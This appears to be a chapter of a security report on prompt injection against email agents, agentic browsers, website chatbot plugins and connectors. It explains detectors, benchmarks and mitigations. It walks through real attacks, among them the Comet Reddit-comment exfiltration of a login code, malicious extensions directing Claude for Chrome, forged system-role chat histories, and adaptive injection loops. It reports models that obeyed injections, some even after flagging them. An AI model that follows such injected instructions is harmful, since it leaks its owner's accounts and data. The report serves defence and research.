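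*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises Sublime's findings on messages that went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's organisation. Each included a fake invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company, a soon-to-expire discount and an invented earlier conversation. The attackers also hid text telling any agent reading the mail to forward the message and its PDF to an address at the target's organisation, apparently to get the invoice into the accounts-payable process.

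Because the forwarding address was inside the company, a rule against sending mail outside it would have allowed the forward, and so would an approved list that covered the company's whole domain. If the agent obeyed the instruction, only a list of exact addresses or a person checking the message could have stopped it. The attackers also did not need the agent to pay anyone, because a forwarded invoice might look more legitimate to the next person if it came from the controller's account.

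Sublime tested the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent does not name any agent that forwarded the message or any company that lost money as a result. The campaign is good evidence that criminals now write for email agents, but not that the method works. It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether it had worked, because a forwarded email looks the same whether the controller or an agent forwarded it.

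One public experiment suggests that a well-instructed agent can resist many attempts. Irarrázaval (2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*) invited anyone to email an OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secret. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

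The attempts were not independent, however. The agent at first processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of later messages, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, the agent wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. Its written rules also prohibited revealing the targeted file, and it was told not to reply to email. A real attacker could choose a goal that the rules don't mention, such as hiding one message from a summary.

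The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which had carried out all 15 harmful requests in the group-chat tests by Zhao and colleagues. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but their results are a reason not to treat resistance to injection as a fixed property of a model. The flood of mail still cost Irarrázaval more than $500 in model fees and led Google to suspend the agent's email account for three days.

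### What spam filters and sender checks can catch

Spam filters look for signs of bulk or malicious mail, such as a sender with a bad reputation, a known phishing link or an infected attachment. They will stop some injections that show these signs, but an injection can also arrive in a single polite message with no link or attachment, from an address with no history.

Filters can also search for hidden text, but legitimate mail contains some of the same features. Microsoft found that its first rule for invisible characters also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Software can instead remove such characters before the model receives the email, without having to decide whether the sender meant harm. Neither measure helps when the misleading text is visible. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a case in which an invented email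 conversation was enough to mislead a summariser.

Sender authentication uses three standards to check only whether a message really comes from the domain it names. SPF lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature showing that the signing domain handled the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to match the domain in the visible "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

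These checks can stop a stranger from sending mail that appears to come from the owner's exact address. This helps protect an agent that takes orders by email if the harness accepts orders only from that address and only when authentication succeeds. The checks do not assess a message's content. An attacker can register a new domain, set up all three standards correctly and pass. The checks also do not verify the sender's display name, so "Chief Executive" can appear above any address. A message from a colleague's hijacked account also passes because it does come from the colleague's domain.

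Authentication also does not verify the history inside a message. When an email quotes an earlier exchange, a valid signature shows only that the domain signed the whole text, including anything the sender made up. Fraudsters already use this against people. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails, sent through a third-party delivery service, in which someone posing as a chief executive asked for a payment of nearly $50,000 and forwarded an invented conversation with a supplier as support. A model that receives such an email gets the conversation as plain text, with nothing to distinguish it from a real one.

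### Detecting injection in an email agent

A detector designed for agents can use information that a spam filter lacks, such as what the owner asked for and what the agent is about to do. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested this idea in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. They argue that an injection must pass through several stages to do harm: the assistant must retrieve the email, existing defences must miss it, the model must call a tool, and the call must have the recipient and content the attacker wants.

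The study's main data came from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The dataset has about 460,000 entries from two phases and records how far each attack got. Nearly all the emails reached the model, about half got past the defences, and under 1% succeeded completely.

Hashmi and colleagues measured detection mainly by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged messages that are attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

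F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and low precision or low recall pulls the score down. When the researchers trained and tested a text classifier on a random mixture of the two phases, it predicted whether an attack would trigger a tool call with an F1 of 0.527. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.077. For predicting whether an attack would succeed completely, the score fell from 0.167 to zero. The second test is closer to real use, where a detector faces attacks written after its training, so vendors' results from random splits deserve some suspicion.

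Later stages appeared easier to predict. Once the assistant had called a tool, the classifier predicted whether the call had the attacker's intended recipient with an F1 of 0.939, even across phases. Hashmi and colleagues take this as a reason to check the details of a tool call separately. The advice is sensible, but the F1 score supports it less strongly than it seems to. The same classifier scored only 0.625 on another measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If about 89% of the tool calls had the intended recipient, a program that always answered "yes" would also get an F1 of 0.94.

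The full detector combines a text classifier, a classifier for each stage, a set of written rules and a comparison between the owner's request and the retrieved email. For example, the comparison checks for an email that calls for sending a message when the owner asked only for a summary. A formula turns all the signals into one risk score. Operators can use a lenient threshold to select messages for human review, or a strict one, with few false alarms, to block an action or ask for confirmation.

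At the strict threshold, the detector averaged an F1 of 0.406 across five test sets, compared with 0.216 for the best of five existing detectors. Most of the improvement came from the comparison with the owner's request. A version with only the text classifier and rules scored 0.281, and one that relied on the comparison scored 0.386. Adding the stage classifiers raised the score further, but by less than the variation between runs.

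An earlier text detector wrongly flagged 65.2% of harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as technical instructions or discussions of security. Adding some of these texts to the training data reduced the figure to 0.6%. This matters in an office, where ordinary mail is full of instructions and people will soon switch off a detector that blocks too much of it.

The researchers also compared their detector with a general language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which they simply asked to judge each text:

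| Detector | False alarms on harmless look-alikes | Attacks caught in an NVIDIA test set | F1 on LLMail-Inject | F1 on BIPIA, another injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmi and colleagues, lenient | 27.7% | 100% | 0.665 | 0.745 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, strict | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.665 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, default setting | 1.5% | 75.2% | 0.919 | 0.630 |

The strict detector missed nearly every attack in the NVIDIA set, which covers nine kinds of work besides email. The general model did better on average without special training, although it was small and far from the newest. Hashmi and colleagues defend their design because it runs locally and does not need a paid model call for every email. Privacy is another reasonable argument for it, since an outside judge would have to receive the owner's mail.

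A language model that checks email for attacks has to read the attacker's text, which exposes it to the attacks on AI security tools that Sublime Security found in real mail. The researchers showed that the simpler detector is also vulnerable, because an attacker who knew its internal weights could make it miss attacks. They have not yet tested it in a working email agent, where the model might ignore an attack that the detector missed, and a false alarm would interrupt the owner.

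## Web browsers and computer-use agents

Browsing agents open web pages, click links and fill in forms for their owners. Some are browsers with an assistant built in, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Others are extensions, or add-ons to an ordinary browser, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Computer-use agents operate a whole desktop, usually by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. An attacker can reach a browsing agent just by putting text on a page it later visits, whereas reaching an inbox assistant requires sending something to its owner.

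### How an agent sees a page

The harness can give the model a web page in several forms. The fullest is HTML, the code the browser uses to draw the page, including comments and labels that no visitor sees. The harness can also extract the text, often as Markdown, a simple format that keeps headings and links but drops most of the code. It can instead provide the accessibility tree, which browsers build for blind people's screen readers. The tree lists the page's headings, links, buttons and form fields by name, so it also helps an agent find what it can click. A screenshot gives the model roughly what a person would see.

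The form in which an agent receives a page affects which injections reach the model. White text on a white background is easy to read in the HTML but hard to see in a screenshot, and a comment in the code usually disappears when software converts the page to Markdown. An owner watching the agent work may therefore see nothing suspicious on a page that contains an injection. Computer-use agents that rely on screenshots don't receive most text hidden in code, but they receive everything on the screen, which can include another window or a pop-up notification from a chat app.

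### Several authors on one page

A shop's product page may contain the seller's description, customers' reviews, visitors' questions and advertisements from another company. The web address identifies the shop but not who wrote each sentence. If the harness returns the page as a single tool result, the model receives all of this text under one label, even though an owner who trusts the shop may not trust its reviewers.

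Attackers place injections in space that other people provide. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of them found on live sites. They classified 9,960 of the injections as being in blocks of user-generated content and another 8,432 as being in the body of a shared document.

### Acting inside logged-in sessions

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small file called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so the site treats those requests as coming from that person. The browser's same-origin policy stops code on one site from reading another site's data, so a recipe site open in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next.

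A browsing agent can read a recipe site in one tab and the owner's bank page in another, because it uses the browser as the owner does. If the agent follows instructions injected into the recipe site, it can open the bank's page with the owner's cookie, read it and type what it found somewhere else. The same-origin policy still restricts the recipe site's code, but the attacker can act through the agent instead. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told Forkast that agentic browsers "dismantle that security boundary". Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious page could get an assistant to do things that a conventional browser would block.

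Web developers have met similar problems before. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code to run as though it were part of a trusted site. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks on several agentic browsers that worked much like these two, including leaks of data from one site to another. The defences that developers spent years building against the older attacks mostly depend on the browser not carrying information between sites on an attacker's instructions.

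### The Comet disclosure

The first widely discussed case was a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found it in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how a Reddit comment could lead to the theft of a Perplexity account. The comment's instructions were behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.

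In the demonstration, the user only opened the Reddit page and clicked Comet's button for summarising it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. The assistant then copied the email address from the user's Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code, and opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, to read the code. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have logged in as the user.

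Each step used an ordinary browser function. The assistant did not need to break into Gmail or learn a password, and the attacker did not need to control Reddit. The attacker also did not need a server to receive the data, because it leaked through the public comment thread.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published its findings a week later. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. Brave was developing a competing agent at the time, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, but its account describes the sequence of events in enough detail to make the failure clear.

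Perplexity also had earlier evidence of the risk from Trail of Bits, a security company it hired to test Comet before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Like Brave, it attributes the problem to a failure to treat outside content as untrusted. Later in 2025, the security company LayerX used an attack it called CometJacking to make Comet send data from connected Gmail and Google Calendar accounts to an outside system (Schneier, *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, 2025).

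Comet's vulnerability seems to have been typical of AI browsers. Brave later found injection flaws in other AI browsers and called the problem "a systemic challenge", as quoted by Willison in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity demonstrated attacks on Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome (also called Claude for Chrome), Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. The attacks needed only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim did not have to click anything, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

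PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* describes two of the demonstrations in more detail. A social media comment redirected Atlas, and an email redirected Claude in Chrome. Across the products, the agents sent phishing messages, shared files, intercepted account-reset messages and reached programs on the user's computer that outsiders could not normally contact. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible against products from several leading developers, but they provide little evidence of how often an attempt would work.

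### When the attacker is another extension

In all of these cases the agent read hostile content. Researchers have also taken control of browser agents through malicious extensions, which send the agent instructions once the victim has installed them.

Two reported flaws in Claude for Chrome let outsiders give the assistant instructions. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, researchers at the security company Koi showed that a malicious website could silently send prompts to the assistant, and Anthropic patched the flaw. In late April 2026, LayerX reported another flaw, which it named ClaudeBleed. Anthropic's extension accepted commands from the claude.ai website without checking which script on the page had issued them, so another extension able to run a script there could direct Claude.

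Anthropic responded in May by limiting such commands to nine fixed tasks. Three of them read the owner's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start these tasks, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person or a script had clicked the button. By default the owner had to approve the task, but it ran immediately if the owner had turned on a mode called "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

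Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension, dated 7 July, and confirmed that the check was still missing. No patch was available on 14 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the May fix was weak because it changed what an outside extension could ask for without changing who could ask.

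Manifold classifies its finding as indirect prompt injection, which seems a poor fit because Anthropic had written the prompts and the attacker could only forge the owner's request to run one. Like the OpenClaw errors that confused one sender with another, the flaw was in the software around the model, so it worked the same way whether the extension used Claude Opus, Sonnet or Fable.

BragJack, which Forever Security published in September 2026, extended this kind of attack to five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes the design they share. A component inside the browser can see pages and take actions, and a model on the vendor's servers directs it. The component accepts commands only from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. Forever Security's extension inserted code into that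 page and sent the component commands as though they came from the vendor. The extension needed only two common permissions, including the one that lets ad blockers change web pages.

What the extension could do then depended on what the vendor had given its assistant:

| Ability gained | Chrome | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the AI agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
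| Read files on the computer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use the camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read the browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account, though the company says it received bug bounties for all five. Nobody had seen the attack used against real victims.

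A hostile extension is harder to deliver than a hostile comment because the victim has to install it. Once installed, it sends commands through the vendor's own channel, so it doesn't have to trick the model into following them. Users can reduce this risk by removing extensions they don't need or by running the agent in a separate browser profile with no other extensions, though neither step would have helped against the Reddit comment.

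### How well detectors work in different views

Earlier tests of browsing agents, such as the 2025 benchmark WASP, relied mainly on attacks that researchers had written. BrowseSafe++, by researchers from Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University, draws 32,187 of its 38,675 injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest come from the team's previous benchmark, BrowseSafe.

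Chen and colleagues built the set by filtering more than a million pages that a classifier or a keyword search had picked out. Three language models each labeled every page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six labels were "injection". They then replaced private details, left the injection's wording unchanged, and made a control copy of each page without the injection. Every page exists as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

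Without the control copies, a detector could score well for the wrong reason. If the attacked pages came mostly from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, it could learn to recognise forums rather than attacks. Legitimate pages also contain many instructions, such as button labels and help text, and these appear in both the attacked and control copies.

The team used the pairs to train its own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. If x⁺ is an attacked page, x⁻ its control and f the detector's score, the training minimises

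L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalises the detector for misclassifying a page, and the penalty is larger when the detector is confident in its wrong answer. The second term uses softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and rises as z grows. This term is therefore small only when the attacked page scores well above its control, by a margin set by m. The constant λ, 0.75 for the text detector, sets the weight of this term.

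The table gives F1 scores, followed in brackets by the share of harmless pages wrongly flagged. The general models received a written detection policy but no special training.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 (1.4%) | 0.933 (7.4%) | 0.930 (5.8%) | 0.933 (6.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 (14.3%) | 0.913 (15.1%) | 0.916 (13.8%) | not tested |
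| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 (22.7%) | 0.901 (19.2%) | 0.907 (17.5%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 (4.0%) | 0.849 (3.8%) | 0.844 (4.8%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.800 (45.9%) | 0.795 (33.3%) | 0.832 (26.4%) | 0.787 (28.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.780 (48.4%) | 0.718 (28.8%) | 0.784 (39.5%) | 0.375 (6.7%) |

No view was best for every detector. BrowseSafe-Guard did best on HTML, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the accessibility tree. Switching to screenshots made little difference to Flash-Lite's score but halved GPT-5.4 nano's. In Markdown, the share of attacks detected fell by about 4 percentage points for one type of attack and about 16 for another, even though every view contained the whole injection. A developer who tests a detector on HTML and then gives the agent Markdown therefore does not know how well the agent is protected.

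Combining views can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when a warning in any of the three text views counted. This approach requires more computation and produces more false alarms, since a harmless page has three chances to trigger one.

Chen and colleagues' published results break detection down by view and attack type, but not by language or position on the page. About 89% of the injections contain English, so the overall figures are a weak guide to attacks in, say, Thai or Hindi. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, most often because it is English text on a page in another language. Position should matter little to BrowseSafe-Guard, because it scores a page in short overlapping windows and uses the highest score.

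The scores probably overstate the performance of all the detectors somewhat, because the selection process excluded any injection that the voting models failed to recognise. BrowseSafe-Guard also had the advantage of training on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. Hashmi and colleagues' email detector did much worse on attacks from a later phase than on a random sample, and these detectors could show the same drop. The researchers recorded a date for each live injection, so others can test detectors on later attacks.

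### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

A model that can identify an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues showed 15 models each attacked page twice, once asking them to classify it and once giving them an ordinary task. In 74% of cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

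These figures include any movement towards the injected instruction, even adopting a tone or format that only the injection had asked for, so they are not attack success rates. The researchers also told the agents to finish the task without stopping for confirmation. In a separate test that counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.1% of tasks. The comparison still suggests that developers could get some protection from a model's existing abilities by making it inspect a page as a separate step before starting work on it.

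The original injections also had a low success rate because they did not change after a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues built a program that analyzed why each attempt failed, revised the injection and tried again, up to 64 times per task. On 1,024 tasks, the success rate rose from 2.1% to 30.7% against Sonnet 5 and from 0.5% to 65.2% against GPT-5.5. Against the other five agents, which were mostly older or smaller models, the success rate rose to between 78.8% and 95.4%.

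After each failure, the program could examine the agent's behaviour and reset the task. An attacker cannot do this in a stranger's browser, but can install the same browser and practise there before publishing anything. The 64-attempt figures are therefore a reasonable estimate for a patient attacker who prepares for a known product and task, but too high for someone who guesses once.

Making the agents change something was much harder than corrupting their answers. Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's intended answer on 40.6% of the tasks where the attack targeted the answer, but carried out the attacker's action on only 7.9% of the tasks where it targeted an action. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. The gap was smaller for the weaker agents.

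Chen and colleagues also put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. Against the adapting attacker, it reduced the attack success rate from 78.9% to 60.4% after eight attempts, but only from 93.6% to 84.2% after 64. The agent also completed fewer tasks that had no injection, 91.2% instead of 97.9%, because the detector blocked some harmless pages. In 182 of the 194 attacks that got past these defences and changed something, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to check.

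### How common injections are on the live web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published the largest public count of prompt injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection. They then checked the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 hosts.

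The true number must be higher, since a phrase search misses injections worded in other ways. The researchers also found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task directly, but many of their search phrases describe exactly that, so subtler attacks were less likely to appear in the sample.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections found in the crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisers, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar contributions. After adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They sorted these injections by aim, and some had more than one aim.

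| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Discourage reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

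Most of these instructions come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. A photographer who tells AI systems not to copy a biography, for example, is not trying to steal from anyone. The text still counts as prompt injection, because neither the agent's operator nor its user authorised it, and an agent that obeys it may fail at a legitimate task. The figures give no evidence that many public pages are designed to steal from people who use AI browsers.

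About 70% of the injections were in places a browser never displays. More than half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Software that collects pages in bulk may keep the headers, but an agent that works from the visible page normally wouldn't receive them.

The injections were also not very effective. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections found on the web, using four ways of presenting a page and 5,200 trials in total. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Structure probably helps because it shows that a sentence comes from, for example, a comment or a footer. That is a reason to preserve it when preparing pages for a model, although the BrowseSafe++ results show that it doesn't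 make every detector more accurate.

BrowseSafe++ gives a more worrying picture of attackers' aims. It labels 6,887 of its injections, about 18%, as exfiltration attempts, compared with fewer than 0.1% in the crawl. Some of the 6,887 come from the older benchmark. But even if all 6,488 injections from that benchmark were exfiltration attempts, at least 399 from live sites would be too. That is 1.2% of the live-site injections, still more than ten times the share in the crawl.

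The studies' results differ partly because they drew on different sources. An agent using its owner's accounts can open private documents and mailboxes, which a public archive does not contain. BrowseSafe++ includes 6,612 pages from shared documents and 1,355 from email. Security researchers testing the browser may also have created some of the pages. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pages the agent read in total, so readers cannot calculate from their data how often a user would encounter an injection.

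Detectors are harder to use when injections are rare. If injections were as rare as in the crawl, BrowseSafe-Guard's 1.4% false-alarm rate on HTML would produce roughly 1,700 warnings about harmless pages for each real injection. An agent that reads mail and forums will encounter attacks more often, but most of the warnings a person sees will still be false.

### Limiting what a browser agent can reach

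Nobody who builds or studies these products has shown a way to make the model reliable enough by itself. Schneier regards prompt injection as a fundamental property of current language models. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, expected the concept of an agentic browser extension to prove "fatally flawed". Anthropic's post announcing Claude for Chrome was mostly about security risks and compared injections to email phishing. Perplexity's researchers and their colleagues conclude that their own detector "slows adaptation but does not stop it". The remaining protection has to come from restricting what an agent can do after an injection redirects it.

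After the Comet disclosure, Chaikin and Sahib made four recommendations. The browser should keep the user's request separate from page content when it sends both to the model. Software should check each proposed action against what the user asked for. The agent should need the user's confirmation before sensitive actions, such as sending an email. Agentic browsing should be separate from ordinary browsing, so that users don't accidentally give an agent access to all their accounts. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released ChatGPT Atlas.

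A logged-out mode is a strong form of this separation. The agent runs in a browser session without the owner's cookies, so every site treats it as an unknown visitor. In the Comet demonstration, the assistant would have found login pages instead of the owner's account details and Gmail, and it could not have posted a reply on Reddit as the owner. In this mode, the owner can't delegate tasks that need an account, such as answering mail or reordering groceries. The mode also doesn't prevent corrupted answers, which the adapting attacker in BrowseSafe++ found easier to produce than actions. A logged-out agent could still recommend the wrong product because of a planted review.

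Site permissions are less restrictive. The owner or the software lists the sites where the agent can work, and the harness blocks the rest. If Comet's assistant had been limited to Reddit while it summarised a Reddit page, it could not have fetched the login code. This works when the hostile text and the valuable data are on different sites. It does not stop an email from redirecting an agent inside the owner's mailbox, as in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, because the owner has to allow the mail site for the agent to be useful there.

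A confirmation prompt can help in that situation, provided it appears just before the action and shows exactly what the agent will send and to whom. A person asked to approve a public Reddit reply containing their own login code would probably refuse. The protection is weaker when the request looks like normal work. With the July flaw in Claude for Chrome, for example, the user would have seen a request to run one of Anthropic's own Gmail tasks and might have assumed they had clicked on it by mistake.

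These limits depend on the browser being able to identify which site the agent is using. If a computer-use agent controls the whole desktop, a list of permitted websites does not restrict its access to the mail program, the file manager or a password manager left open in another window. A closer equivalent to site limits for such an agent is a separate virtual machine with only the files and accounts needed for the task. As with Manus's cloud machines, any real account the owner connects is still exposed.

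## APIs, connectors, repositories and skill files

A model called through an API initially has access to almost nothing, whereas a browsing agent can reach everything its owner's browser can. The developer's program sends a request, the model returns text, and the exchange ends. If the developer wrote the whole request and the program only displays the reply, the risk is no greater than in a private chat without tools. The exposure comes from the other people's text that the developer adds, the message role given to that text, and the tools the developer connects.

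### Three designs for one task

The simplest model for handling a company's customer messages is a classifier that sorts each one as "billing", "technical" or "other", with ordinary code that rejects any other output. Every message is untrusted content, but an injection can at most cause a wrong label. How much that matters depends on what the label triggers. A misfiled question wastes a few minutes, but the company loses money if a wrong label releases a refund without review. A CV scorer is the same kind of classifier, and Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages aimed at hiring systems.

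The company could instead put a support chatbot on its website and have it search the product pages before answering. If those pages include customer reviews, what one customer writes can affect the answer another customer gets.

An agent with write access can issue refunds or edit customer records, so an injection can change things outside the conversation. How much it can change depends on the account the developer gave the agent. If the developer used an administrator's key because it was quicker to set up, a successful injection can make the agent do anything that key allows.

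Outside text can reach these systems by several routes:

| Entry point | Who may have written the text | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add to the collection | When a search matches it |
| Tool result | Anyone whose text the tool returns | After the model calls the tool |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | Usually before the model calls any tool |
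| Skill file (operating instructions that an agent loads) | Its author, or anyone who can edit it | When the agent takes up a matching task |
| Stored memory | The agent, perhaps after reading hostile text | In later sessions |
| Repository issue or code | Often any member of the public | When the agent works on the project |

### Chatbot plugins on ordinary websites

Many of the people who make these choices are not security specialists. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that website owners can install to add a ready-made chatbot. They found traces of the plugins on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024, and on 17,474 by April 2025. These totals overstate the number of live chatbots, since 125 of the 200 sites they visited had a working one.

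A model keeps nothing between API calls, so a chatbot's software must resend the earlier conversation with each new message. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, stored this history in the visitor's browser and accepted whatever the browser sent back, so a visitor could insert replies the chatbot had never given. With seven of the eight, a visitor could also insert messages under the system role, which gave them the same authority as the operator's instructions.

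Kaya and colleagues tested forged messages on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the chatbot's hidden instructions worked on 1% of the sites, and adding a forged message to the history raised that to about 55%. They also built a simulated shop and tried to make its sales chatbot write computer code, which a real site's owner would have had to pay for. With a loosely worded system prompt, five OpenAI models complied in 98% of trials when the forged message had the system role, in 52% when it had the assistant role, and in none when the visitor could only send an ordinary user message.

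The plugins also mishandled text from the websites themselves. Fifteen of them could copy a site's pages into the chatbot's reference material, and none of the fifteen separated the owner's text from the public's. Of 100 randomly chosen online shops, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from customer reviews. Only one plugin gave the copied text the tool role. Seven used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. (For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had to infer the role by questioning the chatbot.)

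To measure the effect of the role, Kaya and colleagues planted a review in their simulated shop that was meant to make the chatbot search for a competitor's product and show the results. They tested 11 models with the same review in different positions. The "hardened" prompt instructed the chatbot to refuse tasks outside its job.

| Position of the retrieved text | Success with a loose prompt | Success with a hardened prompt |
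|---|---|---|
| Added to the system prompt | 41% | 35% |
| User message | 31% | 38% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% |
| Tool result | 13% | 6% |

This comparison was missing from the OpenClaw group-chat tests, where the attacker's messages carried the user label and emails did not. Here the wording stayed the same, and the review succeeded two to six times as often under the user role as under the tool role. This supports the view that labelling contributed to the group-chat failures. The averages are rough, though. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each faced ten trials per setting. Many complied either nearly always or never, so a different selection of models could have given quite different averages.

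Using a more capable model did not make it safer to put untrusted text in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the review's instructions in nine of ten trials when the review was part of the system prompt and in one of ten when it was a tool result. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 never followed them. Kaya and colleagues think that more capable models follow system prompts more faithfully, including any untrusted text in them.

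Careful system prompts also did little to protect tools. In another test, a visitor tried to make the chatbot post a link of their choice to a company's Slack workspace. Ordinary user messages succeeded in 37% or 38% of trials with each of the three system prompts tested. In April 2025, the researchers found 144 live chatbots with tools switched on, just two months after the most popular plugin began offering them.

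In October 2024, the researchers told the developers of all eight plugins about the forged histories. The developer of the most popular plugin moved the history to its own servers by December, which protected about half of the affected sites. Another developer replied that some customers' workflows relied on changing messages, and added only a warning in the logs. The researchers also warned these two developers about text copied from web pages, and neither had acted by the time the paper appeared.

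### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector lets a model read from or act in another service, such as a mailbox, file store or code host. Developers once had to write one for each combination of service and AI product. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard, so a single connector can work with many agents.

The connector is a small program called an MCP server. When an agent starts, its harness requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, inputs and plain-language description, which the harness adds to the model's input. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server, which carries it out. The server often works through the owner's account. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that GitHub's server gives an agent access to private information this way.

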